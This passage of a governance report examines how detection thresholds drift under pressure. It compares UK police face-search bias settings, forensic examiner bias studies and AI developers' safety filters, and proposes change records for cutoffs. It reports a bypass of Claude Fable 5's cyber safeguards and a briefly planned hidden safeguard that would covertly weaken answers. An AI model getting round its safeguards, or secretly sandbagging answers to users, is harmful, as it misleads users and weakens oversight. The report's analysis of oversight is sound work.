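| Whether a model meets a threshold | Test results, the advice and the reasons for the decision | Whether equally qualified people would have agreed |
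| Whether to give a user special access | The application, the criteria and the user's later activity | What rejected applicants would have done |
| Which filter setting a customer chooses | The setting and samples of blocked and allowed content | Harm to people outside the service |
| Whether to change a rule | The old and new wording, the timing and the stated reasons | Whether the company would have made the change without a commercial reason |

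The public can most easily notice rule changes, because anyone can compare two published versions. Exceptions for individual users are the hardest to notice, since privacy and security are good reasons to keep the application files confidential. An independent reviewer could still read a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, and check whether similar applicants got similar decisions.

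Findings about models fall in between. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. A reviewer with those records could see when leadership rejected the SAG's advice. If leadership acted without consulting the SAG, the reviewer would have no advice to compare with the decision.

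## How pressure moves a threshold

People who dislike a threshold's effects complain to whoever sets it. The complaints are usually lopsided, because false positives and false negatives affect different people, some of whom never learn that an error happened. British police chiefs tightened the threshold on a national face search in September 2024, then loosened it a month later when their own forces objected. Anthropic tightened one of Claude Fable 5's filters in June 2026 after an order from the US government, and loosened another in August.

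### The face search in the Police National Database

The Police National Database is an intelligence system that UK police forces share. Officers can submit a picture of an unknown person, called a probe image, such as one from CCTV or a doorbell camera. Software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs and lists the closest matches. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), the government's short account of an independent test of the software.

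The software gives each comparison a similarity score and leaves off the list anyone who scores below the face-match threshold. Without a threshold, every search would return somebody, even if the person in the picture had never been arrested. A false match can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, but it does no direct harm to the person in the picture.

The Home Office commissioned the test from Britain's national measurement institute. The department received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) uses internal police documents to reconstruct what followed. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of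 women, Black people, and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

Under the higher threshold, the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledges in its documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex, and also records the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

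### What the test found

The full results appeared more than a year later in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the table, a false match is a search for someone not in the database that returned at least one candidate.

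| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, white subjects | False matches, Asian subjects | False matches, Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At 0.8, the threshold the laboratory chose for comparing groups, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. It was between 2.2% and 5.2% for the three age groups up to 41, and 0.1% for older people.

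The standard error of the figure for white subjects is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if one volunteer had produced all the false matches. This makes the claim that Black women have "almost 100 times" the rate of white women very imprecise, but the gap between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be chance.

That ratio also depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the false match rate for Black women was 71.6%, about five times the rate for white women. Raising the threshold made false matches rarer for every group but distributed the remaining ones more unequally. Judging by the ratio alone would therefore favor 0.7 over 0.8, even though Black women would face seven times as many false matches at 0.7.

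The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The official *Summary* reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at "the operational setting". In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 and below reach 99%, so police were probably using 0.8 or a lower one. At 0.75, the false match rates are several times as high. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the test database, so each search has many more chances of finding a stranger who looks similar.

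### What the forces lost

In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well posed, and if police images were as good, the change should have troubled few people. But a blurred CCTV image scores lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold loses more true matches in police work than in the test. The National Physical Laboratory notes that picture quality may require a different threshold.

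The forces may therefore have had a fair point, but a count of leads isn't enough to establish it. At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have removed about 10,500 results. If one in ten of those had included the right person, police would have lost about 1,050 useful leads and avoided 9,450 useless ones, which would make the reversal hard to defend. If eight in ten had, police would have lost 8,400 useful leads and avoided only 2,100 useless ones, and the higher threshold would look poorly chosen. Before it decided, the council could have had a sample of the lost results checked against the outcome of each investigation, though a month was probably too short for that.

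The forces also complained about the error they could see. An officer notices when a search comes back empty, but a person who appears wrongly on a list of candidates usually never finds out and has no way to complain.

### Who knew, and when

Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the problem only about a week before it made a statement. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

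Another minister, Hanson (2025), replied in the written answer *Biometrics* that the Home Office had briefed the regulator before publication. Both statements can be true, since the briefing apparently came a few days before publication on 4 December. Police chiefs had learned of the bias about 14 months earlier.

Hanson also told Parliament that independent testing helps ensure that police use settings where bias is negligible. The testing led police to use such a setting for about a month. According to the official summary, the software at its operational setting is more likely to wrongly include some groups in a limited set of circumstances.

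The government's main defence was that people check every result. A trained user compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police must find other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the government bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The APCC represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, and its leads on the subject concluded that police had started using the technology without adequate safeguards.

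### The position in 2026

In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on what the threshold should be, so the decision is left to a member of the profession that wants the leads.

The replacement algorithm may make the conflict much smaller. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds, the new algorithm found every person it should have and produced no false matches in any group. No change of threshold could have achieved this, because it required software that was better at telling faces apart. Poor pictures will probably still produce doubtful scores, so someone will still have to choose a threshold for them. In March the police had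 not yet tested the new system in operation.

Inspectors reported in November 2026 on how the human checks work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, says that some investigators did not know that a face match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some had acted on possible matches without enough checking, which in a few cases led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, exposing the people in them to a risk of false matches that they should not have faced at any threshold.

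Until November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This was weak reassurance because the reports left out people whom police had questioned and released. Russell Webster, whose website covers drugs and crime, writes that retrospective face recognition contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

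On 4 November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police face recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Live face recognition

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. An officer may stop a falsely matched passer-by within seconds.

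The threshold for these systems is much easier to find. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police used a minimum of 0.6 until July 2024 and has used 0.64 since, and that South Wales Police also uses 0.64. The National Physical Laboratory recommended 0.64, and the Home Office adopted it for its own cameras. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a government data release, lists the threshold for every session at the port of Holyhead. These figures can't be compared with the 0.8 above because each algorithm has its own scale.

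Small changes to the threshold matter here too. An earlier test by the laboratory found more false matches at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, with a significantly higher rate for Black subjects, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The stricter settings may still be biased. An academic argued in The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) that the sample was too small to show that they had removed the bias.

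Police forces can still set a threshold below the recommended 0.64 without asking a court. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found no law that sets the threshold, only guidance from the College of Policing to keep false alerts at "an acceptable level". In February 2026 Jones confirmed that the Home Office had not set a limit on acceptable misidentifications.

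Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex Police responded to evidence of bias by suspending its cameras while it worked on the algorithm. Essex could do this without affecting other forces, whereas the threshold in the Police National Database applies to all of them.

### Claude Fable 5, from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a deliberately larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic expected users to find the filters frustrating, and said at launch that it aimed to reduce false positives and narrow the biology filter as soon as possible.

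Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities.

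The government's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Outsiders therefore know the government's reasons mainly from Anthropic, the company it restricted. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed someone had found a way to bypass the safeguards.

There was a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a belief. The safeguards were the main difference between a model for the public and one that Anthropic considered too risky to release widely. Nobody could yet be sure that the bypass wouldn't also work for more serious tasks. If it had, a very large number of people could have gained access to Mythos 5's abilities. OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability.

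Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

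### The new classifier and the return

Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

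The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

By Anthropic's account, the new classifier blocked something that did little harm. The expected-cost rule would justify a stricter filter if a miss turned out to be worse than the company had thought, or if dangerous requests had become more common. Anthropic's tests were evidence against a stricter filter, since a weaker model could do the same work. The change did help get the product back on sale. The government may have had information that it didn't share, and it had reason to want a reported hole closed even if nothing dangerous had yet come through. But the fix caused more false alarms for programmers, and Anthropic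 did not say how many.

The 99% block rate also applies to only one known technique. The test did not measure how often the filter misses variations of that technique or different ones.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

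The company said that refining the filter before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and that it had since consulted internal and outside experts on narrowing it. This is consistent with what it said at launch. The company may also have been responding to customers, who had complained since the first days that the filters were too broad, and who could take their business elsewhere.

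Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each reason contributed, because either planned refinement or commercial pressure would lead to a looser filter within a few months. A target set in advance would have helped separate them. If Anthropic had written in June that it would loosen the filter once a new version missed no more than 2% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, critics could have asked in August whether the new version met that target. Anthropic instead promised in June to narrow the filter "as soon as possible", which was compatible with almost any date and miss rate.

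### How the two cases compare

| Change | Main source of pressure | Effect | Time taken | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police threshold raised, September 2024 | Test results showing bias | Fewer false matches, fewer leads | Six months from the draft findings | December 2025 |
| Police threshold lowered again, October 2024 | Police forces | More leads, more false matches | About a month | December 2025 |
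| Fable 5 cyber filter tightened, June 2026 | US government | Reported technique blocked, more coding flagged | 18 days | At once |
| Fable 5 biology filter loosened, August 2026 | Customers, Anthropic's own plan, or both | Fewer harmless requests rerouted | About two months from launch | The same day |

Police forces wanted more positives because each match is a possible lead. The US government also wanted more positives, which in its case were blocked requests, while Anthropic's customers wanted fewer. Each party complained about an error that it could see or feared being blamed for. False positives affected Black women in a custody database in 2024 and programmers who got a weaker answer in 2026. The programmers could at least see a notice that their request had gone to another model.

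The size of the threat explains some of the difference in speed. The forces had to persuade a council of their own chiefs, which took a month. The US government had already stopped Anthropic from selling the model, so it did not have to persuade the company. An order that removes a product from the market gives the developer a strong reason to make whatever change will end the order soonest, even if another change would reduce harm more.

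Secrecy made the police reversal easier. If the council had announced in September 2024 that it was raising the threshold to reduce racial bias, it would have had to explain publicly in October why it was lowering it. Anthropic had to explain its changes because customers had noticed both the shutdown and the false positives, but it gave only the direction of each change, not the resulting error rates, so outsiders don't know how large the changes were.

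### Keeping case details from the examiner

Pressure can move a threshold without a complaint or an order. An examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may need less similarity before declaring a match, and may not notice having lowered the threshold.

In a study published in 2006, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two co-authors tested this with five working fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. They didn't recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that these were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Three now said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and only one repeated the original answer.

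Five people is a small sample, and a famous mistake is an unusually strong hint. A second experiment, by Dror and David Charlton, used more ordinary details. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases. For half the pairs, they were given information that pointed against their earlier answer, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. They changed 4 of 24 decisions with this information and 2 of 24 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the two changes made without any prompting are also worrying.

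Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian found a larger effect in 2011 with a DNA mixture from a rape case. The original analysts knew that another suspect had implicated a man, and they concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Of 17 analysts who saw the same data without knowing about the case, one agreed, four called it inconclusive and 12 excluded him. Some of this variation is the ordinary disagreement between laboratories that the NIST studies found, but the original conclusion was clearly unusual.

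Withholding relevant facts, such as a confession, from an examiner can keep them from being counted twice. Under the expected-cost rule, an examiner deciding alone should use the confession, because it raises the probability of a match. But a jury also weighs the confession. Suppose that a confession and a partial print each multiply the odds of guilt by 10, so that together they multiply them by 100. An examiner influenced by the confession may report the print as though it multiplied the odds by 100 by itself. A jury that then adds the confession will multiply the odds by 1,000, counting the confession twice.

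### Sequential unmasking and blind verification

Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA laboratories in 2008. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions, which Dror helped develop, extend the method to other kinds of evidence. The examiner may revise the first reading but must record what changed and why. In the Mayfield case, such a record would have shown reviewers how the examiner's reading had shifted.

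In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first answer. If a laboratory sends only identifications for checking, every verifier knows what the first examiner concluded. To keep the check blind, the laboratory also has to send exclusions and inconclusive results, which takes time.

Researchers have tested the problem more thoroughly than these remedies, and not every test found that hints lead experts into error. In a 2009 experiment, Glenn Langenburg and colleagues told examiners of a supposed earlier verdict. The examiners gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than a control group, while novices tended to follow the hint. The best evidence for blind checks is indirect and comes from Ulery and colleagues, who found that no two examiners made the same false identification.

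The checks on police face searches are not blind, because the investigating officer receives the picture after a trained operator has confirmed the match, and reviews it alongside the rest of the evidence. The order of the candidates can also influence people. In 2012 Dror and colleagues secretly changed the position of the true match in lists from a fingerprint database, and gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal work. The examiners missed more true matches when these were lower in the list, and made more false identifications near the top. A face search also presents its best match first, so shuffling the list before an officer sees it would be a simple protection to try.

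### Laboratories independent of the police

A committee of the US National Academies recommended a more drastic protection in 2009, asking Congress to pay to move public forensic laboratories out of the control of police and prosecutors. A laboratory director who depends on a police chief for money and promotion may find it hard to report that the evidence is inconclusive, even if nobody asks for a different answer. Most American laboratories stayed where they were, but Washington, DC, opened an independent one in 2012 and Houston followed in 2014.

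The closest test concerns individual experts, because an experiment on whole laboratories would be very hard to run. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They told some experts that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, even though nobody had asked them to and the scoring systems came with detailed written instructions.

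Independence from the police removes only one source of pressure. Managers at the independent Washington laboratory still concealed a mistaken firearms identification, as described above. Houston's laboratory, which tests itself with unannounced mock cases, is a more encouraging example. An independent laboratory that never tested itself could still be wrong.

Independent measurement also had a limited effect on the police database. The National Physical Laboratory measured and reported the bias but had no say over the threshold. Its findings persuaded the police chiefs for about a month, until the forces using the system told them about the drawbacks of the threshold change.

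### What AI developers could copy

Complaints are not an input to an AI filter's score, so protections against pressure should cover the people who choose the filter's rules and cutoffs and judge its errors. Developers could try adapting several of the forensic protections.

One safeguard is to set limits on both false alarms and misses before launch. Anthropic's researchers chose cutoffs within a false-alarm limit when they built Constitutional Classifiers, which shows that the method is practical but not that a limit would survive angry customers or a government order. The wording of the limit would also matter. In the police figures, a 1% limit on false matches overall would have allowed a threshold of 0.85, where the overall rate was 0.2%. Applying the same limit to each group would have ruled out that threshold, because the rate for Black women was 1.2%.

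Checking an error limit also requires a large enough test. If a filter makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. The 60 Black women in the laboratory's test account for roughly 600 searches, if every volunteer contributed equally. Even if none of those searches produced an error, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated pictures of the same 60 people are not independent trials.

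A developer could also require a second signature, with written reasons, for every change to a cutoff or to the rules behind it. The police reversal suggests that written reasons are not enough, since the council recorded both the benefit of the higher threshold and the objection to it, and still lowered it. The second signature is more likely to help if it comes from someone responsible for the kind of error the change would increase. For the police database, that could have been the data protection regulator. For a refusal filter, the company could require the head of customer support to sign when it makes the filter stricter, and the head of safety when it makes the filter looser. An emergency change could take effect with one signature and expire after a month unless the second person agreed.

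The AI counterpart of blind verification would be to give reviewers a mix of requests flagged by the old and new filters, without telling them which filter flagged each request or which filter the company hopes to release. The reviewers would judge whether each request was harmful, and someone else would calculate the error rates.

These measures are largely untested as protections against pressure on AI thresholds, but a developer could test them cheaply with Dror's method. It could give two groups of staff the same error curves, tell one group that a large customer had complained about false alarms, and ask both to recommend a cutoff. If that group recommended a looser cutoff, the difference would show how far a single complaint had moved the recommendation. The company could then repeat the exercise with the limits or the second signature in place to see whether the difference shrank.

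## What is written down and what is published

Outsiders can check a threshold decision only if someone recorded it at the time. In the 2011 murder appeal, the judges had no notes of the points that the police examiners had relied on. Forensic laboratories have since worked out what examiners should write down and when. AI developers publish a good deal about their filters but very little about individual cutoffs.

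### What fingerprint examiners now record

The public inquiry into the Shirley McKie case made 86 recommendations in 2011. Needham, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative practise in forensic science and academia*, describe four about notes:

- Examiners should always take notes on marks that they consider complex.
- They should take notes when they make a fresh comparison because prosecutors have asked for a report.
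- Each examiner should keep separate notes at every stage of the work.
- Note-taking should become normal practice for all comparisons.

The Forensic Institute's *Comment on the Scottish Fingerprint Inquiry* describes other recommendations that experts record and disclose the whole basis of their opinion, so that the court could understand it and the defence could assess it.

The Scottish service accepted every recommendation. The Fingerprint Quality Standards Specialist Group's *Note of the meeting held on 16 January 2012* (2012) records that officials working on a British quality standard worried that full notes on every mark could critically slow identifications. Scotland addressed this concern with a single sheet of check boxes for each mark, which examiners can update if they change their minds. Scottish Legal News' *Police Scotland’s biometric practices come in for criticism* reports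 that a later official review found Scotland had carried out all the relevant recommendations.

England seems to have moved more slowly. Needham and colleagues cite a 2016 account that British examiners made few notes, if any, once they judged a mark good enough to compare. The pressure to change came from compulsory accreditation under ISO 17025, an international standard for laboratories. Needham and colleagues helped one English bureau prepare for accreditation. The bureau's old system recorded the outcome and some details for a database search, but not the reasoning.

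In one study, 31 examiners assessed eight marks in the old way, with a blank box for reasons. Two months later they assessed the same marks using software that prompted them with specific questions, and they generally recorded more, and more consistently. The bureau then adopted a tick-box form, which the accreditation body approved. The study shows that a form improves notes, but it didn't measure how far other bureaux had changed.

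### Why the first notes matter

An examiner who writes notes afterwards already knows the conclusion the notes have to support. Needham and colleagues point out that nothing then shows whether the notes match what the examiner thought at the time.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, measured how much examiners change their reading of a latent print after seeing the comparison print. They gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software showed the comparison print only after the examiner had marked the latent print's features, and it saved every later change. In 90.3% of identifications, the examiner then added or deleted features.

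Most of these changes can't have been serious mistakes, because only one identification in the study was wrong. A real match can draw attention to detail that the examiner had overlooked. In the one false identification, though, the examiner had added almost all the matching points after seeing the comparison print. The Madrid error happened in a similar way. One case is too few to show that heavy revision predicts error, but it is a good reason to keep the first version.

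A final chart alone would not show the revisions. Ulery and colleagues cite Evett and Williams's finding that British fingerprint examiners under the sixteen-point rule first reached an "inner conviction" and then used the comparison print to "tease the points out" of the latent print.

### What AI developers publish

The fullest public record of an AI model is usually its system card, and some cards now include dated change logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists corrections made on 11 and 25 June. One correction changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Without the log, a reader comparing the two versions might have thought Anthropic had revised its judgment.

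OpenAI keeps a similar log for GPT-6 Astra. In September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test, but the log entry doesn't give the old scores. OpenAI also warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. To follow a model over time, a reader would have to save each version of the card.

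Developers also publish lists of what they block. Anthropic's support page for the Fable models lists the categories with examples. It gives 6 August as the date of the biology classifier's update on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow, so for a time the same request could be treated differently depending on where a customer bought access. OpenAI states that it applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18, in areas such as eating disorders and sexual content, but gives no numbers.

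An average rate per session does not show how often a filter flags individual requests. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. If each session has 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flag. If each session has a single request, the same 4.9% means that the filter flags nearly one request in 20. The launch figure also includes both correct flags and false alarms.

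Companies keep some records internal. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent summarized an internal safeguards report but left out details that might help attackers. Outsiders can read which layers of protection exist but cannot check how OpenAI set them.

The public record for a single filter usually lacks the current cutoff, the earlier cutoffs, the name or job title of whoever approved them, and how heavily a miss was weighed against a false alarm. Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the history of a cutoff on Fable 5.

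### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. It promised to tell users whenever one of these filters sent a request to a weaker model. Anthropic described another safeguard, for requests about building frontier language models, in the 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement.

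The original wording is no longer in the card, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted it on his blog. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model read it
- adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
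- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average again understates the effect on those organisations. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests.

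Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help because the model could speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. That explains why it limited the help, but not why it hid the limit. It may have hidden the limit because a determined user who sees a refusal knows to reword the request and try again, while one who gets a poor answer may not realise there is a limit to get around.

Hiding the safeguard also made false positives almost impossible to find. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its filters, but users can't report a block they don't know about. A researcher whose harmless request set off the safeguard might have blamed a bad answer on the model's limits, or trusted it. Anyone testing Fable 5 on such tasks might have unknowingly published a score for the weakened version.

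Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back.

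By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The system card's log entry for 11 June records that the safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. The US government's order took Fable 5 offline the next day.

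Users of Anthropic's apps now see which model answered. Developers who use its API get refusals labeled by category, so they can count blocks by type and compare the counts month to month.

The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection, since the restriction remains. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

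Critics could attack Anthropic's general policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. But users can't tell from a published rule whether it has affected a particular answer. The log entry records that Anthropic replaced the safeguard but doesn't include the text of the old description, so the public record of the exact wording depends partly on people like Willison having copied it.

### What the law requires

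California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

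New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice relies more on reports to regulators. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. If it updates either, it must log how and why, with a version number and date. It must also keep a detailed description of its safeguards that the AI Office can request. The company publishes summaries, without the sensitive parts, where they are needed to manage the risks.

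OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, mentions classifiers as one way to monitor models after release, but the thresholds it sets out are capability tiers.

None of these three sets of rules expressly requires a developer to publish or justify the cutoff of a single classifier. A large enough change to a cutoff could still matter legally. OpenAI's framework calls for a documented justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If the justification depended on a filter catching 95% of dangerous requests, a new cutoff that caught only 70% would undermine it, and under the EU code the company should then update its report. In California, a filter change might not count as a substantial modification, because it leaves the model unchanged.

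SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that advertised a 95% catch rate and then loosened its filter without saying so could violate this rule. The rule also gives developers a reason to publish less, because a developer that never published a catch rate would have nothing to correct.

### A change record for one threshold

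A developer could record each change on a form short enough to fill in within an hour. Experience with fingerprint examiners suggests that the form should have specific questions instead of a blank box. Every number, date and name in this example is invented. It assumes a million biology requests a day, 50 of them harmful.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Biology request filter, version 4 |
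| Written rules in force | Biology policy, version 7 |
| Old cutoff | 0.62 |
| New cutoff | 0.70 (looser) |
| Reason | Too many coursework questions blocked |
| Evidence | 2,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless requests, none used in training |
| Expected false positive rate | From 0.40% to 0.15%, or from 4,000 to 1,500 requests a day |
| Expected miss rate | From 3.0% to 3.8%, or from 1.5 to 1.9 requests a day |
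| Assumed costs | One miss is as bad as 5,000 false alarms |
| Proposed by | Head of customer support, 3 March |
| Approved by | Head of safety, 5 March |
| Takes effect | 10 March |
| Review date | 10 June |
| Measured effect | Left blank until the review |

A reviewer can use these entries to check the decision. Each day, the change prevents 2,500 false alarms on harmless requests and lets through 0.4 more harmful ones. Under the assumed weighting, those extra misses are as bad as 2,000 false alarms, so the change is worth making. It would not be worth making if a miss were more than 6,250 times as bad as a false alarm.

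The reviewer can also see that the evidence is limited. The looser cutoff missed 16 more of the 2,000 harmful test requests, but allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 26. At 26, the filter would miss 0.65 more harmful requests a day, which is as bad as 3,250 false alarms, and the change would do more harm than good. The head of safety might reasonably have asked for a larger test before signing.

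Staff should complete every row except the last before the change takes effect, and nobody should overwrite those entries afterwards. This follows the rule that fingerprint examiners mark the latent print before they see the comparison print. If the filter turns out to miss 6% of harmful requests, the company can't claim that it expected that rate.

The company needs the same form when it retrains the classifier, rewrites the rules or updates the underlying model, even if the cutoff stays at 0.70.

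The form also has to contain enough information to be understood later without the original requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, which protects customers' privacy. By the June review in this example, the requests that prompted the March change would be gone, but counts would remain, along with test cases that the company has permission to keep.

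### Whether publication helps attackers

Some of this information would help attackers. A list of requests that got through is close to a set of instructions, and miss rates by subject or language would show attackers where to focus. Announcing that a filter has become looser encourages people to retry methods that used to fail, although attackers who test the filter regularly would soon find out anyway.

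Other entries would help attackers very little. The cutoff is hard to use without the scores, which users normally can't see. The approver's job title, the review date and the false positive rate reveal almost nothing about how to get past the filter. False alarms also affect the public, who have the best claim to know how common they are. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for misses than for false alarms, and a company that withholds information on both needs a separate reason for withholding it on false alarms.

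The usual reply is that an independent auditor can read what the public can't. A developer could publish the direction of each change, the reason, the approver's job title and the effect on false alarms, and give the auditor the complete form. The public would have to trust the auditor about misses, which is better than having to trust the developer.

Confidential access only works if the auditor knows there is something to look at. British police chiefs had kept written reasons for moving their face-search threshold, but the data protection regulator didn't learn of the bias in the searches for more than a year. An auditor of AI filters would need prompt notice of every change as well as the right to read the records.

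## How to detect that a threshold has drifted

Threshold drift is a change in what a system blocks, or in what an examiner calls a match, that nobody decided on or recorded as a change of threshold. The settings may look the same as before, and a change record can only list changes that somebody noticed, so detecting drift requires measuring the decisions themselves.

### Seven ways the line can move

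| What changes | What can stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
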